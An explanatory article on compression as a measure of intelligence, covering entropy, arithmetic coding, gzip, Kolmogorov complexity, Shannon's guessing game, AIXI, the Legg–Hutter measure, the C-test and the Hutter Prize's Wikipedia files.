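# Compression as an intelligence test: from the Hutter Prize to language models that write programs

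## Compression, prediction and shortest programs

Compression as an intelligence test is the proposal that we can measure something of a system's intelligence by how far it can shorten data without losing any of it, since this shows how well the system has found the regularities in the data. The proposal led to the Hutter Prize, which rewards ever smaller self-contained copies of enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract of English Wikipedia. It also led to the KoLMogorov Test, a benchmark from *The Kolmogorov Test* (2025) by Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, in which a language model tries to write the shortest program that outputs a given stretch of audio, text or DNA. Both rest on a small body of theory, mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s, that relates the length of a compressed file to the quality of a prediction and to the length of a computer program.

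### Lossless compression and the counting argument

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can recover the original exactly. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, gives Morse code as an early example, in which common letters such as E and T have the shortest codes and rare ones such as J and Q have the longest. Lossy compression, which is not discussed further, discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, as colour television did with fine differences of hue.

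Two figures measure how well a compressor performs. The compression rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, so lower is better, and a rate above 1 means the data grew. Bits per byte is the average number of compressed bits per byte of the original. A byte holds eight bits, so 8 bits per byte means no compression and 2 bits per byte is a rate of 0.25. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) ran gzip, a common general-purpose compressor, on a megabyte of English news articles from 2026 and got 3.03 bits per byte, a rate of about 0.38.

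No method can shorten every file, and counting proves it. There are eight files of exactly three bits but only seven shorter ones: the empty file, two one-bit files and four two-bit files. A compressor that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same output, and the decoder could not tell which one to restore. The same holds at any length n, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Far fewer outputs are available if each file must shrink by more than one bit, and Mahoney calculates that fewer than 0.4 per cent of files can shrink by even one byte.

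A compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others. The increase can be as small as one bit, which marks the file as stored unchanged. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) gives the worst case for the format gzip uses as five extra bytes per 32-kilobyte block, or about 0.015 per cent.

Compression is still useful because the files people keep are far from a random sample of all possible files. English prose, photographs, software and DNA all have regularities that a random string almost never has. Every compressor assumes that certain regularities will turn up, so one that works well on English may compress audio poorly.

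### What a prediction costs in bits

A compressor has two parts, a model and a coder. The model gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. The coder uses those probabilities to turn the actual symbols into bits, with shorter codes for likelier symbols. A symbol that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

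The logarithm follows from a limit on how many codewords can be short. For a decoder to detect the end of each codeword immediately, no codeword can be the beginning of another. Using "0" as a codeword therefore rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of all possible codewords. In general, a codeword of length l bits uses up a share 2⁻ˡ of the possible codewords, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a condition known as Kraft's inequality. The average length is shortest when each symbol's share equals its probability p, so 2⁻ˡ = p and l = −log₂ p.

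Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A code that gives all eight horses codewords of equal length needs 3 bits to report the winner. Using the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 1110 for the four likeliest horses and six-bit codewords for the others reduces the average to 2 bits, which is the entropy of the race. The entropy of any source whose symbols have probabilities p is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the symbols, and no code that can be decoded unambiguously has a shorter average length.

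### Arithmetic coding, entropy and cross-entropy

The horses' chances were all powers of one half, but most probabilities are not. A code that gives each symbol its own codeword must still use a whole number of bits for each, which wastes space. The waste is greatest when predictions are good. A symbol predicted with probability 0.99 carries about 0.0145 bits of information, but its codeword must be at least 1 bit long.

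Arithmetic coding removes the waste by encoding the entire message as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurs, divides that part in the same way for the next symbol, and repeats this until the message ends.

Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, work through the message "eaii!", where the exclamation mark signals the end. Their first model fits the message poorly, with probabilities of 0.2 for a, 0.3 for e, 0.1 for i, 0.2 for o, 0.1 for u and 0.1 for the exclamation mark. A better model uses the message's own frequencies, which are 0.2 for a, 0.2 for e, 0.4 for i and 0.2 for the exclamation mark, and gives o and u zero probability. With the symbols in that order, the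 intervals then narrow as follows.

| Symbol encoded | Interval, poor predictor | Interval, better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| e | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| a | 0.2 to 0.26 | 0.2 to 0.24 |
| i | 0.23 to 0.236 | 0.216 to 0.232 |
| i | 0.233 to 0.2336 | 0.2224 to 0.2288 |
| ! | 0.23354 to 0.2336 | 0.22752 to 0.2288 |

The width of the last interval is the product of the five probabilities, which is 0.00006 for the poor predictor and 0.00128 for the better one. Any number inside the interval identifies the message, and specifying one takes fewer binary digits when the interval is wider. For the better predictor, the theoretical length is −log₂ 0.00128, or 9.6 bits, and in practice the ten digits 0011101001 are enough. For the poor predictor, the theoretical length is 14.0 bits, and the message needs fifteen digits, 001110111100101, the same length as a plain code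 of three bits per symbol.

The decoder runs the same steps with the same model. The ten digits, read as a binary fraction, equal roughly 0.2275. That lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the portion for e, so the first symbol is e. The decoder then divides that portion, finds the number in the part for a, and continues until it reaches the exclamation mark.

A model can revise its probabilities after every symbol, for instance by giving u a probability near 1 after q, provided that the decoder can compute the same probabilities from what it has already decoded. A language model can therefore be used as a compressor, since at each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the coder produces a code within a bit or two of the length that the predictions imply, however long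 the message.

The two predictors also show the difference between entropy and cross-entropy. The better one uses 9.6 bits for five symbols, or 1.92 bits per symbol. This is the entropy of the message's symbol frequencies, and no predictor with fixed probabilities could use fewer bits on this message. The poor one uses 2.80 bits per symbol, which is its cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average code length when symbols occur with frequencies p but the model predicts them with probabilities q, and is calculated as the sum of p × log₂(1/q). It equals entropy when q matches p and exceeds it otherwise. Here, the poor predictor's wrong probabilities add 0.88 bits per symbol.

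Developers train language models to lower exactly this quantity, also called log loss or log-perplexity. The usual training objective is therefore already a compression objective, as Delétang and colleagues point out. Conversely, any compressor implies a prediction. If adding a u to a text makes its gzip file grow less than adding an x does, then u is the more likely continuation under gzip's implied prediction.

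### How gzip works, and a pattern it misses

gzip contains no model of language. It exploits two kinds of regularity, repeated strings and uneven symbol frequencies, in two stages.

Deflate's first stage replaces a string that has already occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes with a back-reference, which gives a distance to go back and a number of bytes to copy (from 3 to 258). Feldspar (1997), in *An Explanation of the Deflate Algorithm*, uses the line "Blah blah blah blah blah!" as an example. Deflate leaves the first six characters, "Blah b", unchanged. The next eighteen each match the character five places earlier, so it replaces them with a single instruction to go back 5 and copy 18, followed by the exclamation mark. The decoder can copy eighteen characters from only five back because it copies one at a time, and it has already written the sixth by the time it needs to copy it.

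The second stage is Huffman coding, which gives frequent items short codewords. The method joins the two rarest symbols into a pair, labels one 0 and the other 1, and treats the pair as a new symbol with their combined frequency. It repeats this until all the symbols are in one tree. The digits along the path from the top of the tree to a symbol form its codeword. For Feldspar's sample of five letters occurring 16, 32, 32, 8 and 8 times, the code takes 208 bits for the 96 letters, compared with 288 for a fixed three-bit code.

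Deutsch's specification includes a ready-made code table, so the compressed size of the "Blah" line can be worked out by hand. The seven characters sent literally take 8 bits each, the back-reference takes 14 bits, and the markers that open and close the block take 10 in total. The line shrinks from 200 bits to 80, a rate of 0.4, not counting the small gzip file header.

The 256 bytes with values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 255 follow an obvious pattern, but no string of three bytes occurs twice, so gzip has nothing to refer back to. Huffman coding doesn't help either, because every value occurs exactly once. The smallest option in the format is to store the block unchanged, which adds five bytes, for a total of 261 bytes and a rate of 1.02. The Python expression `bytes(range(256))` produces the same data in 17 characters. Yoran and colleagues use a sequence with similar rising runs to explain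 why they want models to write programs, since a program can express a rule, while gzip can only refer back to a repetition.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Mahoney gives a larger example of the same gap. A model that treats the decimal digits of π as independent and equally likely needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per digit, so a million digits take about 415,000 bytes. No coder using that model can do better. Yet programs as small as 52 bytes can print the digits of π. Entropy is a lower limit on compressed size only under an assumed set of probabilities, and those probabilities may fit the data poorly.

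In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure that doesn't assume probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain the main cases in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of ten thousand ones has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string's complexity can be at most slightly more than its length, because a program can contain the whole string and print it. The counting argument also shows that most strings are close to this limit, since fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

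When a computable random process generates the data, the average Kolmogorov complexity is roughly the Shannon entropy. Kolmogorov complexity is also defined for a single object, such as one particular file, without specifying the process that produced it.

The definition does not specify a programming language, but changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Given the shortest Java program for a string, a programmer can attach it to a Java compiler written in LISP to get a LISP program that outputs the same string. The string's LISP complexity therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which does not depend on the string. The same argument with the languages swapped bounds the difference in the other direction.

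That constant hardly matters for long data, but it can outweigh everything else for short data, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) stresses. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bytes, the choice between them can change the result for a gigabyte file by about one part in a million. For a 128-byte sequence, the length that Yoran and colleagues use for their main tests on real data, the same 1,000 bytes are nearly eight times the size of the data, so the test result can depend heavily on the choice of language.

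A more serious difficulty is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be described in a given number of words. Suppose that a 10,000-bit program could compute K. A slightly longer program, of 11,000 bits, could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are more strings than programs of a million bits or fewer. But an 11,000-bit program printed it, so its complexity is at most 11,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer program for K if the threshold is raised high enough.

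Trying every program up to about the length of x and keeping the shortest that prints x does not get round this. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that the obstacle is the halting problem, because some of those programs never stop and no general method can tell which. A short program that has been running for a year may still print x, or it may run for ever.

Upper bounds, by contrast, are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that outputs x. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs x. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but the procedure doesn't indicate when this has happened. Grünwald and Vitányi quote the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on this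 situation: "You know, but you do not know you know".

Practical compressors give upper bounds of the same kind, since a gzip file together with the program that unpacks it is a program for the original data. The bound can be very loose. Mahoney gives the example of a million zero bytes encrypted with the key "foo". The result can be described in one line, but it looks like noise to any compressor without the key. Poor compression may therefore mean that the data have no pattern, or that the compressor failed to find it. Good compression is harder to dispute, because running the decoder shows whether it restores the file.

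### Two-part codes

The better predictor of "eaii!" had an advantage that the comparison left out. Its probabilities came from the message itself, so a decoder starting from nothing would have to receive them first, and sending four probabilities could easily cost more than the five bits they save. A two-part code puts this cost on the books. The total length is the length of the model plus the length of the data once the decoder has the model:

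total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

gzip already works this way on a small scale. When its ready-made table fits a block badly, it builds a table for that block and writes a compact description of it ahead of the data.

A program can serve as the model. If it reproduces the data exactly, the second part is empty and the total is the length of the program, so the length of the shortest such code is again the Kolmogorov complexity. The number of bits counted for a given program depends on a further rule, the program prior. If the program gets most of the data right, the second part lists the corrections. If three values in the run from 0 to 255 are wrong, each correction needs one byte for the position and one for the true value. The 17 characters of Python, six bytes of corrections and a little code to apply them still total far less than 261 bytes. Grünwald and Vitányi describe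 this as separating structure from randomness, with the regularities in the first part and what is left over in the second. A model that is too simple leaves a lot for the second part, while one that is too elaborate adds more bits than it saves. The best balance depends on the amount of data, since the model's bits are counted only once however much data it describes.

If the first part, the decoder's size, were not counted, compression would be easy to fake, because a decoder could contain the whole file and print it on receiving a single bit. Conventional compressors are small programs, so including their size makes a negligible difference, but for language models the difference is enormous. Greene used the predictions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 600 million parameters, to encode the same megabyte of news that gzip had compressed to 3.03 bits per byte, and got 0.80. Counting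 the model's weights at one byte per parameter raised the figure to about 4,801. Greene extrapolated that the text would have to be about 2.88 gigabytes long before the model, weights included, beat zstd, a newer general-purpose compressor than gzip.

Prequential coding avoids sending the model's weights. The encoder and decoder start with identical untrained models and train them in the same way on each piece of data as it arrives, so the decoder always has the weights it needs to decode the next piece. The total compressed size is the length of the code for the learning procedure plus all the bits used to encode the data, including the extra bits needed early on, when the model predicts poorly.

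## How compression came to be proposed as a test of intelligence, 1951 to 2006

The model in a compressor can be anything that predicts the next symbol, including a person. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a human reader as the predictor to estimate the entropy of English. Later authors used his figures as the human score to compare their programs against. By 2006 this comparison had led to a proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence. Meanwhile, work on ideal prediction and on IQ-style sequence problems had produced related proposals.

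### Shannon's guessing game

Tables of letter frequencies give only a rough estimate of the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.70 bits (log₂ 26). Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, calculated that the letters' actual frequencies lower this to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer strings of letters, and short strings miss the influence of whole phrases and sentences. But anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about these longer patterns, so Shannon measured how well a speaker could predict the next letter of a text.

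The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the subject was told the correct letter and moved on to the next. In a passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69 per cent. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash and kept only the letters the subject had missed. This "reduced text" contains as much information as the original, because an identical twin of the subject who always made the same guesses could recover the passage by guessing the letter at each dash and copying the letters that remained. The twin is the decoder and has the same model as the encoder. Shannon remarked that the twin would have to be mathematically identical, not just biologically identical.

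In a second version of Shannon's experiment, the subject guessed each symbol until the answer was right, and the number of guesses for each symbol turned the text into a list of numbers. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess, 8 on the second and 3 on the third. For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred 15-letter samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and added a test in which the subject knew the 100 preceding letters. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. The first guess was right 47 times in 100 when the subject knew three preceding letters, and 80 times in 100 when the subject knew 100.

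These counts show how the subject ranked the possible letters, but not how probable the subject thought each one was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second guess the other 20 per cent. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice between two options, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Alternatively, 60 per cent of the letters might be certain and the other 40 per cent a toss-up between two, which gives the same counts but only 0.40 bits. Shannon proved that, for an ideal predictor, the entropy F must lie between two such extremes:

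Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of letters that the predictor gets right on guess i. The right-hand side is the entropy if every letter is equally hard to predict. The left-hand side is the entropy if each letter is an even choice among a number of options that varies from letter to letter.

The bounds were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per character with no preceding letters known, 1.2 and 2.1 with 14 known, and 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 known. (Plain English text stores one character per byte, so bits per character and bits per byte are the same.) Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error and noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to predict. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, question the statistical validity of the result because Shannon used only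 one subject.

### Betting on the next letter

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King found a way to get the probabilities themselves, by having people bet. Debowski (2018) sets out the scheme. A player starts with one unit of capital and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The bank pays 27 times the stake on the symbol that occurs, so a player who put a share b of the capital on that symbol now has 27b times as much as before. After n letters, with capital Sₙ, the estimate of the entropy is

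log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

Each letter therefore adds −log₂ b to the total, the same number of bits an arithmetic coder would use for a symbol with predicted probability b. A player who always puts half the capital on the correct letter multiplies it by 13.5 each time, and the formula gives 1 bit per character. *Experiments on predictability of word in context* explains that the best long-run policy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities. People may not do so, and any departure from this policy raises the estimate, so the result is an upper bound.

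Cover and King used the Jefferson biography again. According to Debowski, they estimated 1.25 bits per character when a committee of players gambled together. Matt Mahoney, a compression researcher then at the Florida Institute of Technology, thought even this was too high because people tend to overrate unlikely events. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he played Shannon's game with computer models whose entropy was known, to see where the true value usually fell between the two bounds. The simulations suggested 1.1 bits per character or less for English.

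Compression programs were far behind people. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) reduced *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* to the same 27 characters and ran seven compressors on them. The best compressed the first to 1.86 bits per character and the second to 1.94. Kontoyiannis, working with Cover at Stanford in 1996, had asked what made people so much more efficient than machines at this task. If people do better because they understand what they read, a program that closed the gap would have to understand it too, or do something equivalent.

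### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The result is only a pass or a fail, and it can depend on the judge. In principle, a machine could also pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. In 1997, David Dowe proposed ruling this out by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject under discussion. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), this view holds that if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one is more intelligent.

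In 1999 Mahoney went further and proposed replacing the conversation with the compression of a standard text, which gives a numerical score and needs no judge. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) sets out the full argument. It begins with the probability P(s) that a string s occurs in human speech or writing. Nobody can write P down, but people must know it implicitly, since it describes how they speak and write. For instance, they know that "recognize speech" is more likely than "reckon eyes peach", although they sound alike.

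Now suppose that a machine can compute P(s) for every string, including whole dialogues. The judge's question q is a string, and so is the question followed by an answer, qa. The machine can therefore calculate the probability that a person would answer a:

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

If one dialogue in a million opens with a certain question, and six in ten million open with that question followed by "Blue", then the probability that the answer is "Blue" is 0.6. The machine picks its answer at random according to these probabilities. For the next question, q becomes the whole conversation so far. The machine's answers always have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot tell the machine from a person.

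The argument first assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same P, and that the judge uses it to evaluate answers. Mahoney points out that dropping either assumption makes the test easier for the machine. If P differs between people, the judge has to allow for some variation, and if the judge overlooks an unlikely answer, the machine benefits.

Mahoney showed in the 1999 paper that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. If people answer a question with "red" 70 per cent of the time and "fragrant" 30 per cent, a machine that always answers "red" seems more typical than a person. Its answers have a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits under the judge's expectations, compared with 0.88 bits for human answers. But the same machine would fail as a compressor because it gives "fragrant" a probability of zero and so has no code for it.

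The argument is sound for a machine that has P exactly, but it doesn't establish how close an approximation has to be. Average code length weights each question by how often it comes up, while a judge can ask strange ones. A program could compress a huge collection of dialogues almost perfectly and still give absurd probabilities to the answers to a question nobody had asked before. The choice of text also matters, because the sentences in an encyclopedia don't have the probabilities they would have in dialogue, even though it contains much of the knowledge a conversation might draw on.

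### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Another route to compression began with prediction in general. Legg and Veness (2011) trace this route in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, from Ray Solomonoff's papers of 1964 and 1978 to Marcus Hutter's work from 2001 onwards.

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by taking every program that could have produced it so far and computing a weighted average of what they output next. A program of length l bits gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

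*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the preference for simple rules with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it predicts 58. If the program for the longer formula takes 30 more bits, Solomonoff induction gives it about a billionth of the weight of the program for 2k. This turns Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, into a calculation. The shortest programs, which are the best compressions of the data, have the most influence on the prediction. No computer can carry out the full calculation, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

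Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, extends this from predicting to acting. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight that halves with each bit of the environment's complexity, and updates these weights based on what has happened so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, assuming that its later choices will also be optimal. AIXI is not computable either. Mahoney reports Hutter's proof that a version with a time limit t and a length limit l is computable in time proportional to t × 2ˡ. When l is 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

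### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the theory behind AIXI into a definition. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version in *Universal Intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far, whether the rule belongs to a program or a person.
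- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle together with its rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns on average in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes an environment with a 10-bit program count 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

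The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards has a higher Υ because it does at least moderately well in many. AIXI has the highest possible Υ.

Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of programming language, which fixes K, can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, nothing in the definition justifies giving simple environments the most weight.

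Compression corresponds to the predictive part of this theory, which is working out from past observations what kind of environment the agent is in. It leaves out the choice of actions. Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide shows the difference. In each cycle, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and receives 16 times the reward for resting for one cycle. An agent could predict all of this perfectly and still rest forever if it always chose the largest immediate reward, without comparing the rewards that would follow in later cycles.

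Mahoney went too far in presenting Hutter's result under the heading that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ, Hutter names two ingredients of intelligence, compression and the maximisation of utility. The argument for concentrating on compression is that an agent with perfect predictions and unlimited computing power could calculate the best action without learning anything further. But real agents have limited computing power, so planning well is a separate ability.

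### Hernández-Orallo's C-test

Legg and Hutter place their measure beside an older test that needs prediction but no actions:

| | Ideal agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only predicts | Solomonoff induction | C-test |
| The agent also acts | AIXI | Legg–Hutter measure |

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. It consists of letter sequences, like those in IQ tests, that a person or program must continue or complete. Its new feature is a calculated difficulty for each question, based on the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. That length, called Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable, so the C-test uses a variant by Leonid Levin, called Kt, which adds one bit to a program's length for every doubling of its running time. This total keeps growing as a program runs, so a search can give up on programs that would run forever.

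The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and its next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12, and its next letter is g, because two sequences alternate: a, z, y, x backwards, and a, c, e, g forwards in steps of two. Other questions have a gap in the middle, such as a, x, _, v, w, t, u, which has complexity 10 and is missing y. The designers kept only questions for which one rule is much simpler than any other that fits, which prevents disputes over the answer and makes the choice of programming language less important.

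Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, report that the C-test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it. They knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Another weakness is that a specialised program could score respectably on sequence questions and be able to do little else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a program built on the observation that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number.

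A large sample of real text is harder to prepare for in this way, since it contains many kinds of regularity at once. But nobody knows the shortest program that produces it, so a score cannot show how far a compressor is from the best possible result. In 2006 the Hutter Prize combined Mahoney's benchmark with Hutter's theory. Its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the motive: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers."

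### How much a one per cent gain shows

Mahoney's argument and Hutter's theory both describe an ideal, but contest entries usually improve on one another by a few per cent. Neither proves that a program halfway to the ideal is half as intelligent, since the last few per cent of compression might require most of what we mean by understanding.

Very different improvements can also produce the same small gain. At 1.3 bits per character, a passage of 1,000 characters takes 1,300 bits, so a gain of 1 per cent saves 13 bits. A program could save them by raising the probability it gives every character by just under 1 per cent, perhaps through better tuning. It could also save all 13 on one word, by giving it a probability of one half where a rival program gave it about 1 in 16,000, and that might take knowledge of the subject.

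Some enthusiasts nevertheless treated the human score as the threshold for artificial intelligence. When a prize-winning program reached 1.319 bits per character in 2007, Baldrson wrote about it on the news site Slashdot under the title *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*. Two years later a program got below 1.3, but it had nothing like human intelligence. The comparison was loose from the start, because Shannon's text had no capitals or punctuation, while the Wikipedia file has both, along with links, tables and formatting codes. Mahoney had warned that nobody had measured how well people could predict the Wikipedia file. The 1.3 figure was also only the upper bound of Shannon's estimate. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter now uses the lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, which implies that people might compress a gigabyte to 75 megabytes.

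A better defence of small gains is evidence that stronger compressors use more of the structure of language. Mahoney looked for such evidence in 1999 by scrambling Hardy's novel in three ways, swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps were reversible and left the file size and information content unchanged, so any growth in the compressed file came from the loss of patterns the compressor had used. The better compressors generally lost more compression, including when Mahoney swapped words or phrases, which suggests that they had relied more on grammar and meaning. Seven programs and two novels are weak evidence for a general law. Later studies, such as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), compared compression with ability directly in language models.

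### Wording, spelling and understanding

A lossless compressor with a good model needs few bits for spelling, even though it has to encode a text's exact spelling and wording, which may seem to have little to do with understanding the text. Shannon's subject made most mistakes at the beginnings of words, because the first few letters usually determine the rest. A good model therefore uses most of its bits to encode which word comes next.

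Encoding the choice of wording takes more bits, though perhaps not as many as it seems. Mahoney calculated that if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence with the same meaning, choosing one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 1 bit per character, that is a tenth of the bits in a 100-character sentence. The number 1,000 was only an illustration. A sentence with two equally good options at each of 20 points has about a million versions, so choosing one takes 20 bits.

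Hutter's example in the Hutter Prize FAQ shows how understanding can save bits, since a reader who understands more can restore more missing words. The example is a passage about web documents with 12 words removed. A reader can guess "HTML" and "XML" before "documents" just by matching strings, because the same words appear together earlier. Filling another gap with "two" takes some grasp of counting, because a list of two types of character reference follows it. Only someone who knows markup languages would guess that the first missing word is "SGML".

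The saving may still be too small to matter in a contest. In his lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) argues that deep semantic understanding makes the model more complex and is "not paid back in bits saved". He adds that winning programs often exploit formatting and the conventions of Wikipedia, and that nobody knows how far they learn grammar or meaning. This is compatible with Hutter's example, because understanding can save a few bits on every page and still, in a two-part code, add more bits to the model than it saves if the text is too short. In 2006, Mahoney acknowledged that none of the common types of compressor modelled text beyond the level of words.

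### Why people are poor compressors

People understand text, but nobody can losslessly compress a book in their head. If intelligence and skill at compression were correlated, people should be good at compressing text.

Mahoney replies that people are good at the difficult half of compression, which is judging what text is likely. They see at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail at the coding, which requires the encoder and the decoder to use exactly the same probabilities. No two people would agree on these, and one person's estimates change with learning and forgetting. This is why Shannon's imaginary twin had to be mathematically identical. A computer meets the requirement easily because it can repeat a calculation exactly. In the guessing and betting experiments, people only had to predict the text, and they did far better than the programs of the 1990s.

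The reply works for adults reading ordinary prose, but Legg and Hutter also consider a young child, who knows a good deal about how to interact with the world but would get little help from that knowledge in compressing an encyclopedia. A text compression test therefore measures knowledge of what the text is about as well as the ability to find patterns. Hutter accepts this in the Hutter Prize FAQ, where the target is an adult's knowledge. He estimates that the one-gigabyte file holds about as much knowledge as an average adult has, excluding pictures.

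### Lossless or lossy

People are much better at lossy compression of text: they remember the important ideas and can restate them in other words. Mahoney agrees that a program able to do the same would be a powerful demonstration of artificial intelligence, but notes that human judges would have to decide whether the restored text was good enough. The test would lose the objectivity that made compression attractive.

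Hutter gives further reasons for requiring an exact copy in the Hutter Prize FAQ. The Wikipedia text contains few errors, and every contestant faces the same ones. Apparent noise may also have a pattern. Some typing errors, such as y for z, depend on the keyboard layout and therefore on the writer's country, and a compressor that connected these errors with the article's topic would have learned something real. Anyone can also turn a lossy compressor into a lossless one by adding a table of corrections.

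The last point is correct, but the corrections in the resulting two-part code count towards the score. A program that captured the meaning perfectly but didn't model the author's style would need extra bits to encode every choice of word, and it could lose to a program that predicted phrasing well but captured little of the content. Noise that is the same for every program doesn't change the ranking, but it makes progress look smaller. If 20 megabytes of a 110-megabyte record were pure noise, a new program would have to shrink the other 90 megabytes by 1.2 per cent to improve the total by 1 per cent.

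## The Hutter Prize and the one-gigabyte Wikipedia file, 2006 to 2026

Marcus Hutter launched the prize in the summer of 2006 with a fund of 50,000 euros. The file to compress was enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March of that year. In February 2020 Hutter switched to enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same dump, and raised the fund to 500,000 euros. An entry's score is the total size in bytes of the files submitted. It depends on how well the program predicts Wikipedia's text, but also on what the Wikipedia file contains, which submitted files count towards the total and how much computing the rules allow.

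### What enwik8 and enwik9 contain

Both files hold Wikipedia's pages as raw text from a database dump. Mahoney counts 243,426 page titles in enwik9 in *About the Test Data*. Of these, 85,560 are redirects, which only send the reader from one title to another, and about 158,000 are articles. Each page opens with a header in the markup language XML that gives an identification number, the time of the last edit and the editor's username. The redirect from "AdA" to "Ada programming language" fills about a dozen lines, nearly all header. When Mahoney stripped enwik8 of headers, tables, link codes, punctuation and capital letters, 70 of its 100 megabytes remained.

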